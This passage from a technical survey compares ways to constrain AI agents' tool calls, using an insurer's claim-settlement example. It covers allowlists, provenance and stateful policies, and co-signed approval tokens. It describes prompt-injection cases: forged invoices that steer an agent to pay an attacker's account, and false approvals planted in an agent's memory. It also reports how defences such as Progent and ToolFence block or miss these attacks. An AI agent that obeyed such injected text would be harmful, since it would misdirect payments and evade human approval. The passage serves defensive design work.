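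The sixth step also fits the insurer's needs poorly. In the published algorithm, the approval requirement is a single setting for the whole passport, so turning it on for C-1042 would make the €300 settlement wait for approval too. The reference software doesn't implement this step yet, and companies that want approvals have to build them into their own applications.

The paper's main evidence is a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. On the easiest tier, a permissive policy set high limits and allowed any recipient, and 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). On the hardest tier, which had a restrictive policy, none of the 879 attempts succeeded and the $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

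The paper's author, Uchi Uchibeke, discloses that he founded the company that develops and runs the product. A bigger problem is that the same software ran on both tiers. On the easier tier, it allowed 581 of the 586 transfers that reached it because the policy permitted them, and seven other wins date from before the company had fully connected it. The contest therefore compared a loose list with a strict one. It never tested the strict limits in the prompt alone, so it can't measure what enforcement adds. The trial by Palumbo and colleagues is better evidence of that, because it put the same airline and retail policies first in the prompt and then in code.

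The paper is also unclear about how strict the strict policy was. It describes the policy once as having no capabilities and a $0 limit, and elsewhere as permitting transfers to listed recipients within limits. Under the first description, nobody could have won, whatever they wrote. The paper also doesn't report the number of legitimate transfers on the hardest tier, and an agent that couldn't move any money would have scored zero too.

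### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write most of the rules and a conventional program supervise the changes. A Progent rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the arguments and a fallback for blocked calls. In this language, two of the insurer's rules would read roughly as follows:

```
allow  settle_claim when { 0 < amount and amount <= 500 }
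forbid settle_claim when { 500 < amount }, fallback request user inspection
```

Progent checks the called tool's rules, starting with the forbid rules, and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The fallback can end the run, ask the user, or send the model an explanation so that it can try something else. Conditions can compare values, look them up in a list or match text patterns, but they can refer only to the call's arguments and fixed values. They therefore can't check the €2,000 daily total or the handler's role.

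An allowlist that serves every task permits more than any single task needs. The claims agent must be able to settle any claim, even though the current request concerns only C-1042. Progent therefore has a model write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads any outside data. The model may propose an update to the policy after a tool returns a result.

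Since that result could contain an injection, Progent passes each proposed update to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Every other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. To tell them apart, the solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If an update raised the limit from €500 to €5,000, a settlement of €501 would be such a call, so the update would be an expansion. An update that allowed only €300 exactly would be a narrowing.

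This guarantees that an injection can't silently give the agent new powers, but not that the remaining powers are the right ones. Suppose the policy for C-1042 allows settlement to any account, and the forged invoice leads the model to propose the attacker's account as the only permitted payee. Because the new policy allows a subset of what the old one did, Progent would apply it automatically, then block the correct payment and allow the fraudulent one. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires as outside Progent's scope.

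A company can also write fixed rules that apply to all tasks and take priority over the model's. The paper claims that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules do, but its algorithm guarantees only that calls the fixed rules forbid stay blocked. Calls that the fixed rules don't mention go to the policy the model wrote. The insurer would need to forbid settlements above its limit explicitly, because otherwise the model's policy could allow them.

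With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs the software approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them would have taken little work. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

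An independent test found a much greater downside. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 harder tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. On average, an agent had 33 tools and needed seven steps, compared with about 20 tools and three or four steps on AgentDojo. Every task also required the agent to change its plan along the way and follow a legitimate instruction it found in outside material, such as a request to log in before paying.

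| Agent's model | Tasks completed without Progent | With Progent | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

The columns for completed tasks come from runs without attacks. With GPT-4o, the number of completed tasks fell from 32 to 4. Li and colleagues found that Progent assigned permissions inaccurately when there were many tools, and that the errors built up until it blocked almost every useful tool. Blocking that many tools also makes an agent hard to misuse, so the low attack rates mean less than they appear to.

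The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the current system, because Li and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Progent paper, used older models, and told the agents never to ask for confirmation. The losses are still large, and they came from policies that a model wrote for each task. The insurer's four hand-written entries would not change from task to task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, even with Progent's checking tools.

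### General policy languages and a shipped product

The insurer doesn't have to invent a format or adopt one made for agents. Companies already use general policy languages to control what employees and programs may do. In Cedar, the rule for small settlements might be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"claims-agent",
  action == Action::"settle_claim",
  resource
) when { context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 500 };
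```

The first part names the actor, the action and its target. The `when` clause adds conditions that can use the call's arguments. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a similar rule that lets a user named John process refunds below $500. AWS applies such rules to agents through a gateway that intercepts their tool calls. It released this service for general use in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

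Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the insurer has to implement the third outcome outside Cedar. The host could include the number of valid signatures in the request, and a second rule could permit settlements up to €10,000 when that number is at least one. When Cedar denied the unsigned call for C-1042, the host would test the request again with the number set to one. If Cedar then returned allow, the host would send for an approver.

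Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, is more flexible. Its language, Rego, descends from Datalog, as does the policy language in PCAS, and a policy can return any structured answer, including "ask, two signatures". Rego has no built-in rule that prohibitions override permissions, so the policy author has to write one. If no rule applies and the author has not set a default, the result is undefined, and the surrounding code has to treat it as a refusal.

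GitLab, a software development platform, has a much simpler system. In its beta feature *Agent tool governance*, an administrator gives each tool one of three modes. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking the user, "Always Ask" shows the user a card with buttons to approve or reject the action, and "Always Deny" blocks the tool and hides it from the agent. By default, read-only tools are allowed, while tools that write or delete need the user's approval. An administrator can set rules for a group of projects, and a single project can make them stricter but not looser.

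An administrator could set this up in an afternoon, but a mode covers the whole tool, so the insurer would have to choose between requiring a signature for the €300 settlement and requiring none for C-1042. According to the documentation, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow, so a tool that nobody has classified would run. GitLab gives the agent no tools if the governance service keeps failing, but such failures are probably less common than an administrator forgetting to set a rule.

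| System | What a rule can test | Outcomes | Tool that no rule mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport | Arguments, against the agent's limits | Allow or deny; "ask" not yet built | Denied |
| Progent | Arguments | Allow or block; a block can go to the user | Blocked |
| Cedar | Caller, tool, target, arguments and other supplied facts | Allow or deny | Denied |
| Open Policy Agent | Any supplied data | Whatever the author defines | Depends on the author |
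| GitLab | User's role and the tool | Allow, ask or deny | Allowed |

Cedar or Open Policy Agent seems the better fit for the insurer, because the insurer's rules depend on the amount, the caller and the day's total together.

### Lists that are too wide or too narrow

Somebody has to revise the list whenever a tool, role or limit changes. This is a small job for four tools, but an average AgentDyn task has 33, and with three arguments for each, somebody would have to keep about 100 constraints correct for every role. Keeping them in one file makes them easy to find. *Before the Tool Call* cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had gone back to writing custom rules directly into their code, where a reviewer may have to search several programs for one limit.

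People soon notice when an allowlist is too narrow, because the agent stops working and a handler complains. An administrator under pressure to get claims moving may then replace a precise constraint with one that accepts anything. This is dangerous because nobody will complain about a constraint that is too loose.

AWS offers a log-only mode, which records what the check would have decided without stopping any calls. A few weeks of these logs would show the insurer which legitimate calls its list would block. The logs are much less useful for finding rules that are too broad, because a wrongly permitted call appears as an ordinary "allow". To find overly broad rules, the insurer has to submit calls that should fail and look for permissions that no one has used in months.

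AWS lets developers describe a rule in ordinary language and have a Cedar policy generated from it, but the generated rules may omit part of the original policy. The clinical rules in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* started from a written policy of 56 points in eight sections, and four of those sections produced no Cedar rules because they required a judgement about text. A person should therefore compare the generated rules with the original. Cedar's tools can also translate two sets of rules into logic and prove that they always give the same decisions, as *How We Built Cedar* describes. The insurer can use this to check that tidying its list hasn't changed any decisions, but the check won't catch a limit that was already wrong.

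Some entries have to allow a broad range of values. The insurer's list accepts any text as `payee_account` because settlements may go to garages, hospitals and new customers, and a list of every legitimate account would be out of date within a day. A €300 settlement to the account in a forged invoice would therefore satisfy every entry and need no signature, unless the check also covered where the account number came from.

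## When is a permitted call still the wrong call?

A €300 settlement to the account in a forged invoice passes the insurer's allowlist because the list checks the format of the account number but not its source. Ten settlements of €490 each pass the €500 limit, although together they pay out €4,900. The list also lets the agent settle a claim that no assessor has looked at. None of these mistakes is visible in a single call, so the policy check needs facts about the rest of the run: where each value came from, how much the agent has already paid, and which steps have taken place.

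### Where the account number came from

An argument's provenance is the record of where its value came from, such as the user, a trusted database or an incoming email. A provenance rule limits the sources that may supply an argument. For claim C-1042, the rule could require `payee_account` to match the policyholder's account in the policy record. The check itself looks up that account and compares the two numbers. No model takes part in the comparison, so the attacker's number fails however convincing the invoice is.

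This rule would be too strict for some other claims. For example, a handler might ask the agent to pay a garage directly when the garage's account number appears only on its invoice. A check that accepts only accounts on file would refuse this legitimate payment, but accepting any account in the claim file would make the attack possible again.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, handle this by setting the permitted source separately for each request. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model writes the permissions for the task, using only the user's request and tool descriptions that the host has reviewed. It gives each argument one of three bindings:

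- An attested argument must equal an exact value from the user's request, or from a trusted record that the host fixed before the run.
- A derived argument must match a value that a named tool returned in a named field during the same session.
- The agent may choose a free argument itself, because the value doesn't affect what the call is authorised to do.

The garage's account would be a derived argument, tied to the invoice the handler mentioned, so a number from some other email wouldn't match. Ordinary code then compares each proposed call *c* with a permission *p*, and lets the call run only if

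stage(*p*) ∧ tool(*c*, *p*) ∧ bindings(*c*, *p*) ∧ uses_left(*p*) > 0.

A call is permitted when the task has reached the right stage, the tool is the permitted one, every bound argument has a permitted value, and the permission isn't used up. A tool's output can supply a value but can't create a permission. If no permission covers a call, a second model reviews the call in isolation and may grant one, so part of the protection depends on a model's judgement.

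*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses labels that a person writes in advance. Its policy marks the user's request and selected record fields as trusted, and free text that tools return as untrusted. It also lists the arguments that need a provenance check, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap refuses the call if the recipient appears only in untrusted content. If it also appears in a trusted source, the payment can go ahead, so an attacker can't block C-1042 by quoting the policyholder's real account number in an email.

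Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo:

| System and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | −2.0 points |
| ToolFence, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | −2.3 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |

The two systems' rows aren't directly comparable, because the ToolFence figures average six styles of attack and the AgentCap figures come from a single run per condition. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, so an insurer facing unforeseen requests would probably lose more useful work than the benchmark shows. On InjecAgent, another set of injection tests, AgentCap cut attack success with GPT-4o from 23.2% to 8.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed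 fell by 11.7 percentage points.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only aimed to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The insurer could easily forget to label the free-text notes in a claim file.

In another ToolFence experiment, Li and colleagues measured the effect of the bindings by removing only the checks on argument values. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, the full system cut attack success from 45.4% to 5.1%. Without those checks, attack success rose to 24.0%, and the agent completed only 0.7 percentage points more tasks.

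### The cost of distrusting what the agent reads

A provenance rule blocks the most legitimate work when that work uses values the agent finds by reading. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a company's written policy into checks on tool calls. Its rule for AgentDojo's banking tasks permits payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. The rule cut attack success from 46.5% to zero, but also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. It blocked payment of one genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, the same situation as the garage's.

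Progent made the opposite error on the same tasks, letting 16 attacks through. Twelve of them involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy written from the request contained no account number to check the attacker's against.

The loss was much greater on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. One compiled rule read an argument that its tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. After the compiler replaced it with a rule requiring the user to have named every target, executed attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Claims work is probably closer to the banking tasks, since the insurer has most payees on file.

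Even a trusted record can supply the wrong account. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, NOMOS let the agent send a payment the attacker wanted to someone already in the transaction history. If the insurer accepted any account on file, an injection could send C-1042's money to a different policyholder. The stricter rule prevents this by tying the account to the claim.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, addresses this problem by tracking what influenced the choice of a value, as well as where its characters came from. The system, CXI for short, has a policy that classifies every field of every tool. Fields that can change what an action does, such as a recipient or an approval status, are protected. Let *W* be text that outsiders can write, *X* a protected field and *D* a typed release, which is a value that trusted code has validated for one particular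 field. The rule is then

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*.

For the garage, a model could extract the account number from the invoice, and trusted code could look it up in a register of approved garages. If the number were there, the code would allow its use only as the `payee_account`. The word "approved" in the same invoice could not set the claim's approval status. The agent could still quote the invoice in a letter, since the quoted text would not control any action.

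Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting past the check. In a test of 400 coding tasks, agents safely completed 231. In 73 others, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the output was readable but no authorisation covered its effect, and in 35 the agent took an authorised action that didn't complete the task. Of these failures, only the 61 without authorisation are likely to be work lost to the check, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

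On AgentDojo, agents safely completed 199 of 720 runs, but that total pools six test conditions, so it doesn't measure how much CXI reduces task completion. The absence of escapes also depends on the policy. If the policy had classified `payee_account` as harmless text, a payment to the attacker would not have counted as an escape.

### Small payments that add up

The insurer's cap on the daily total allows four settlements of €490, €1,960 in all, and sends the fifth to a person, who also needs to know about the first four. This is called stateful authorisation, because whether a call is permitted depends on a stored record that each permitted call changes.

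The check has to read and update the total in one step. Suppose the agent has paid €1,600 today and two settlements of €400 arrive together. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to €2,000, and the insurer pays €2,400. A similar race could let two calls use one approval. ToolFence avoids this by reserving a use of the permission in the same step as the check.

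The insurer also has to decide when the total resets. If it resets at midnight, the agent could pay €1,960 just before and €1,960 just after. A rolling 24-hour total would prevent that. Neither version detects fraud, so an attacker who keeps to €1,960 a day could take €58,800 in 30 days without needing a signature. A separate limit per claim would catch ten payments on the same claim, but not one payment on each of ten claims.

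*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for permissions that calls use up. Its core, which checks every call, is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical proofs about a program. Each effect of a call must match a permission in each of two lists, one for what the user permits and one for the application's own limits. The core searches each list in order and deducts a use from the first matching permission that has uses left.

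The proofs show that, for any sequence of calls in a fresh task, both lists cover every effect that the core admits and no permission exceeds its quota. A policy can also make the core accept a recipient's address only from a designated lookup. If a later lookup returns a conflicting address, the core cancels the address for the rest of the task. For C-1042, this would be a verified way to require the account in the policy record.

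These guarantees cover only calls handled one at a time, so the insurer would have to queue settlements that arrive together. They also depend on the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools. If that code executed a different call from the one Lean had checked, the proof would offer no protection. The tools must also do only what their declarations state, and the designated lookup must return the right account.

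Agenra's quotas count uses rather than euros and have no timed reset, so they can't express the insurer's daily total. A quota of four settlements of up to €500 would cap the payout at €2,000 for each task. But it would refuse a fifth settlement of €10, and would start again with every new task. The insurer therefore has to build its own counter, which the proofs don't cover.

A limit on the number of calls has to account for failed payments. Agenra charges the quota before the tool runs and never refunds it, so four rejected payments would use up an allowance of four. ToolFence returns the use if the tool confirms that nothing happened, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. That seems better for payments, because a payment that timed out may still have reached the bank.

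Changing a quota or permission can also have unexpected effects. Suppose one permission on a task's list allows a single payment to the garage, and a later one allows a single payment to the policyholder. An administrator widens the first permission to cover either of them. If the agent pays the policyholder first, that payment uses up the widened permission, and the core refuses the payment to the garage. The agent could also now pay the policyholder twice.

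Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that some changes, such as raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list, can't block a sequence of calls that used to work. Lean can check other changes individually. In a test of 51 changes that the team wrote, the checks certified all 21 that kept every required sequence working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. Raising the quota for sending a report from one to two preserved every old sequence but also allowed a second send.

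### Settlement before assessment

Calls can also arrive in the wrong order. The insurer wants an assessor to examine each claim before anyone settles it, so a precondition blocks `settle_claim` until the assessor's approval is on record. That record must not come from the model, which might state that an assessor has approved C-1042 because the repair invoice contained that sentence.

NOMOS therefore records facts only from the fields of real tool results and from the user's messages. If `read_claim` returned a status of "assessed" for C-1042, the gate would record it and permit settlement of that claim. Only the insurer's staff must be able to set the status field, because the same tool returns text that claimants wrote.

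A NOMOS rule is either a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is true, or a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true. As in Cedar, a prohibition can fail to block a call when a fact is missing, so the compiler generally uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation or authorisation.

The compiler splits the policy document into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each clause five times. Ordinary code compares each proposal with the tools' schemas, and the compiler then keeps the rules that win a majority vote. The schema comparison is necessary because many proposals would have made the agent unusable. For example, the model turned a clause about authenticating customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers.

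On the airline policy from τ²-bench, the code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for structural faults:

| Fault | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Applied to all tools, with no way to narrow it | 11 |
| Read an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 |
| Required a condition that no available tool could satisfy | 5 |
| Required confirmation before merely reading data | 5 |

On the retail policy, 7 of 53 proposals had such faults. After the vote, and once duplicates were removed, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

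A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. One telecom clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they were appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations through the rules. In runs that had completed their task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The insurer could replay last month's settlements the same way before turning on its assessment rule.

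Some policy sentences can't become NOMOS rules. The compiler rejects any proposed rule whose condition isn't in a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has 34 conditions across the three τ²-bench domains, and a person has to write the code that tests each one. Rules about what an agent may say are also out of scope, because the gate checks only tool calls. An instruction to settle promptly once a claim is assessed couldn't be a rule either, because the gate can block a call but can't make the agent propose one.

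Yu and colleagues measured how many of an agent's state-changing calls broke the policy, using Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model:

| Policy | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline violation rate without NOMOS depends heavily on how strictly one reads the confirmation clause. It is 36.8% if a customer's single "yes" can cover a batch of changes. The scoring also covers only the clauses that the team encoded for reference, so the agent may have broken others. Still, the airline agent made about a third as many changes with the gate on and did not complete fewer tasks, so many of its earlier changes were evidently unnecessary.

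### A false invoice that passes every rule

One ToolFence experiment tests all three kinds of rule on the same 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate proposed calls. It starts with a check on the tool's name and adds the other rules one at a time.

| Rules in force | Unauthorised calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool name only | 254 of 285 |
| Plus source of values | 231 |
| Plus stage of the task | 118 |
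| Plus number of uses | 5 |

No version refused a legitimate call. The size of each drop is a poor guide to how common each problem is, because the researchers deliberately added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set. The five remaining calls all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. The provenance rule accepted the account because the user had supplied it.

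Attackers can also corrupt a trusted record before the agent uses it. If an attacker persuades the insurer's customer service to change the policyholder's bank details to their own, their account becomes the account on file. The provenance rule would then allow payments to the attacker's account and block payments to the policyholder's real one.

In AgentLAB, a test of longer attacks, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful action looked like a necessary step in the task. ToolFence cut the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%, compared with zero on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the reviewing model granting overly broad permissions.

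A false repair invoice can pass every payment check without containing hidden instructions. For example, an approved garage might bill the insurer €480 for a bumper it never replaced. The garage's account is in the insurer's register, the amount is below the limit for payments without a signed approval, and the payment fits within the daily limit. An assessor has marked the claim as assessed after looking at photographs. The agent reads the invoice correctly and proposes the payment that the handler asked for. Every value comes from a permitted source and every step is in order, but the insurer pays for work that nobody did, which someone could discover only by inspecting the car.

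## What must a co-signed approval token contain?

Claim C-1042 needs a person's signature because it is for €4,800, which exceeds the limit for unsigned payments. The approval token must carry that person's decision to the payment service in a form the service can check, even if the token passes through software that an attacker controls.

Under the working definition of "co-signed", the policy service and at least one person sign the same call. Other designs combine different signatures. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) pairs a signature from the agent's own hardware-held key with one from a person. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) collects signatures from one or more people, and the company running the approval service has no part in signing approvals. An insurer buying a "co-signed" product should therefore ask who signs and exactly which data they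 sign.

### The fields

If the signatures leave out a field, anyone who gets hold of the token can change that field's value. The token for C-1042 therefore needs all of these:

| Field | Value for C-1042 | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | `settle_claim`, version 2 | An update changes what the call does after the approval |
| All arguments, including the claim and account | C-1042, €4,800, the policyholder's account number | Someone changes the amount or payee, or settles a different claim |
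| Requesting agent and handler | `claims-agent`, `h.brandt` | Another agent uses the token, or the handler approves their own request |
| Approver | `m.keller` | The service accepts a signature from someone with no authority over claims |
| Policy version | 14 | An approval given under old rules still works after the insurer tightens them |
| Audience | The live payment service | A second payment system accepts the same token |
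| Nonce | A random number | Approvals of two identical payments can't be told apart |
| Expiry | 14:45 UTC the same day | Someone uses the token months later |
| Number of uses | 1 | One approval pays the claim repeatedly |

The model's call for C-1042 identified the payee only as "the policyholder's account on file". The policy service has to replace that label with the actual account number before anyone signs. Otherwise, a later change to the policy record would redirect the payment without changing anything the manager had signed.

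A version number identifies the policy only if nobody edits the rules without changing the number. Schrock therefore includes a digest of the policy itself. An approval under one digest can't satisfy a requirement under another, even if both policies have the same name.

### Building the token for C-1042

Two programs can write the same call differently. For example, one might put the amount before the claim number, or write 4800.0 instead of 4800. A person would read the calls as equal, but their digests would differ. The policy service therefore writes the token in a canonical form, using the JSON Canonicalization Scheme published as RFC 8785. This removes spaces between elements, sorts the field names and writes each number in one fixed way. The result is a single line, broken here only to fit the page:

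```
{"agent":"claims-agent","approver":"m.keller",
"arguments":{"amount":4800,"claim_id":"C-1042",
"payee_account":"DE89370400440532013000"},
"audience":"payments.insurer.example",
"expires_at":"2026-10-07T14:45:00Z","handler":"h.brandt",
"nonce":"8f3a1c0e5b7d4926a1e0c4d97b52f368",
"policy_version":"14","tool":"settle_claim",
"tool_version":"2","uses":1}
```

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SUDP* that even with a sound hash function, a bad encoding can defeat the binding because two different calls may produce the same bytes. This could easily happen with account numbers. RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, which are exact only to about 16 digits. If the insurer stored account numbers as numbers, 123456789012345678 and 123456789012345679 would both become 123456789012345680, and a signature for one account would be valid for the other. The insurer must therefore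 store them as text. It should also reject any call that contains the same field twice, since one program might read the first value and another the last.

Next, the policy service computes a digest *d* of the canonical bytes *T* with the hash function SHA-256, and signs it with its private key:

*d* = SHA-256(*T*)

*p* = Sign(policy key, *d*)

The signature *p* shows that the policy service checked this call against the allowlist and found that it needs only one human signature. The approval page can verify *p* before it displays anything, so a compromised agent can't show the manager a call that the policy forbids.

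The manager signs with a passkey, a key pair that a phone, computer or security key creates for one website. Sites request passkey signatures through a web standard called WebAuthn. At an ordinary login, the site sends a random number called a challenge, and the device signs it after checking the user's fingerprint, face or PIN. For an approval, the page sends *d* as the challenge instead of a random number. Ganesan uses the same method and notes that it works with existing passkeys.

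The device doesn't sign *d* directly. The browser puts *d* and the website's address in a short record *C*. The device adds its own data *A*, which identify the site and record whether it verified the user, and signs both:

*m* = Sign(manager's key, *A* ‖ SHA-256(*C*))

The symbol ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. The browser fills in the address, so a signature the manager gives on a fake approval site won't pass as one from the real site. Some passkeys sync between devices through a cloud account, so anyone who takes over the account may be able to sign. Ganesan recommends that approvers use passkeys that can't leave the device.

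The payment service receives the proposed call, the token, both signatures, *A* and *C*. It then makes these checks and refuses the call if any of them fails:

1. The call's tool, version and arguments match those in the token.
2. The policy service's signature is valid for a digest that the payment service has computed itself from the token.
3. The challenge in *C* equals that digest, the address is the insurer's approval site, and *A* shows that the device verified the user.
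4. The manager's signature over *A* and *C* is valid under the public key registered for `m.keller`.
5. The manager may approve this payment, the agent, audience and policy version are right, and the token is unexpired and unused.

### Changing €4,800 to €48,000

Malware on the agent's host might add a zero to the amount after the manager has signed. If it changes only the call, the first check fails because the token still contains 4,800. If it also changes the token, the payment service computes a different digest, and the policy service's signature fails the second check.

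An attacker who had also stolen the policy service's key could sign the new digest, but the token would fail the third check because the challenge in *C* would still be the digest for €4,800. If the attacker put the new digest into *C*, the manager's signature would no longer match, and the fourth check would fail. The attacker would need a new signature from the manager's device to pass both checks.

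Stealing only the manager's device wouldn't be enough either. The thief could sign any digest, but the policy service wouldn't sign a token that allowed €48,000 with one human signature, because the insurer requires two above €10,000.

These checks can't help if the amount was already €48,000 when the manager approved it, or if the page displayed €4,800 while sending the digest for €48,000. A passkey prompt doesn't normally display the payment, so the manager has to rely on the page.

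### Weaker approvals

Many systems accept approvals that aren't tied to one exact call. The last column applies if the software accepts each of these as enough to approve a settlement.

| Approval | What it covers | If the amount becomes €48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the chat | Whatever the model takes it to mean | The payment runs |
| One-time code | Whatever request someone enters it for | The payment runs |
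| Approval of a session | Every settlement until the session ends | The payment runs |
| Ordinary OAuth access token | Every call within its scope | The payment runs |
| Co-signed token | One exact call | The service refuses it |

A "yes" in the chat is more text for the model to interpret. The handler may be answering a question about one payment while the model then proposes another. The approval could also be forged. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent copies a false approval from an untrusted document into its stored history, where it may be taken as real during a later task.

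A one-time code, such as the six digits from an authenticator app, is evidence that someone had the manager's phone at about that time. But the app usually computes the code from a secret and the current time, so the same digits would approve a payment of any amount. An attacker who persuades the manager to type the code into the chat can use it for a different payment.

Approving a whole session is convenient when a handler has 40 small claims to settle, but the manager has to decide before the agent has read the files. If the thirtieth file contains a prompt injection, the agent could carry out its instructions under an approval given before anyone had opened that file.

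OAuth is a common standard that lets a program use another service on a person's behalf. An access token typically covers a scope, such as permission to make payments, and anyone who holds it can use it. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a key held by the program, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key, but a hijacked agent has both. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can restrict a token to a stated amount and payee, but Schrock notes that this still doesn't produce a named person's signature over the exact action.

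An approval can be bound to one call without a signature. When a person approves a call in AGATE, the software stores a digest of the tool and its arguments with the session, an expiry time and the number of uses left. If the recipient changes, the digest no longer matches and the agent has to ask again. AGATE takes approvals only from the host software, never from text the model has read. A stored record is simpler than a co-signed token and may be enough when one system both records the approval and enforces it. However, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that nobody can tamper with the record. An intruder who could edit the insurer's approval database could add an approval for €48,000, but couldn't forge the manager's signature on a co-signed token.

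### The banking precedent

Banks have faced the same problem with online payments. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, requires payment providers to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. This is called dynamic linking, and AP2's *Glossary* describes it as a core requirement of strong customer authentication, the EU rule that payers must prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint.

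A code for €4,800 payable to the policyholder would therefore fail if the amount were changed to €48,000 or the payee to the attacker's account. But the rule doesn't require the code to cover the claim number, so if the policyholder had two claims of €4,800, the same code could settle either one.

The rule is also looser for batches, where the code has to match only the total and the set of payees. If a batch pays €4,800 to the policyholder and €200 to a garage, someone could swap the two amounts without breaking the required link. A co-signed token for a batch should contain the full list of payments.

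### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

A signed approval won't protect the insurer if the agent's host also holds the password or key for the bank's payment system, because an attacker who takes over the host can use it without approval. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), described by Yu and colleagues, keeps the key away from the agent and makes the human approval part of unlocking it.

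The protocol has three roles. The requester is the claims agent, the authorizer is the manager, and the custodian is a separate service that stores the insurer's bank key in encrypted form. The bank doesn't have to change anything, because the custodian sends it an ordinary payment request.

What the manager approves is an operation *o* with three parts:

*o* = (act, bind, valid)

For C-1042, "act" gives the type of action, the bank key to use, and the amount, payee and claim. "Bind" states that only this custodian may redeem the approval. "Valid" contains the expiry time and the permitted number of uses.

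The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes *o*, and the custodian issues a random number *r* that works only once.
2. The manager's device displays *o*. If the manager approves, the device computes β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a hash function and the label is fixed text that stops the result from being reused for another purpose.
3. The manager's passkey signs β. In the same use, it also produces the secret from which the device derives an unlocking key *W*.
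4. The device sends the custodian a grant containing *o*, *r*, the passkey's identifier, *W* and the signature.
5. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry and the other terms, recomputes β from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
6. If everything matches, the custodian uses *W* to unlock the bank key, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

Changing the amount to €48,000 would change H(*o*) and therefore β, so the signature would fail at the fifth step. Even if a bug skipped that check, the stored bank key would remain encrypted until somebody supplied *W*.

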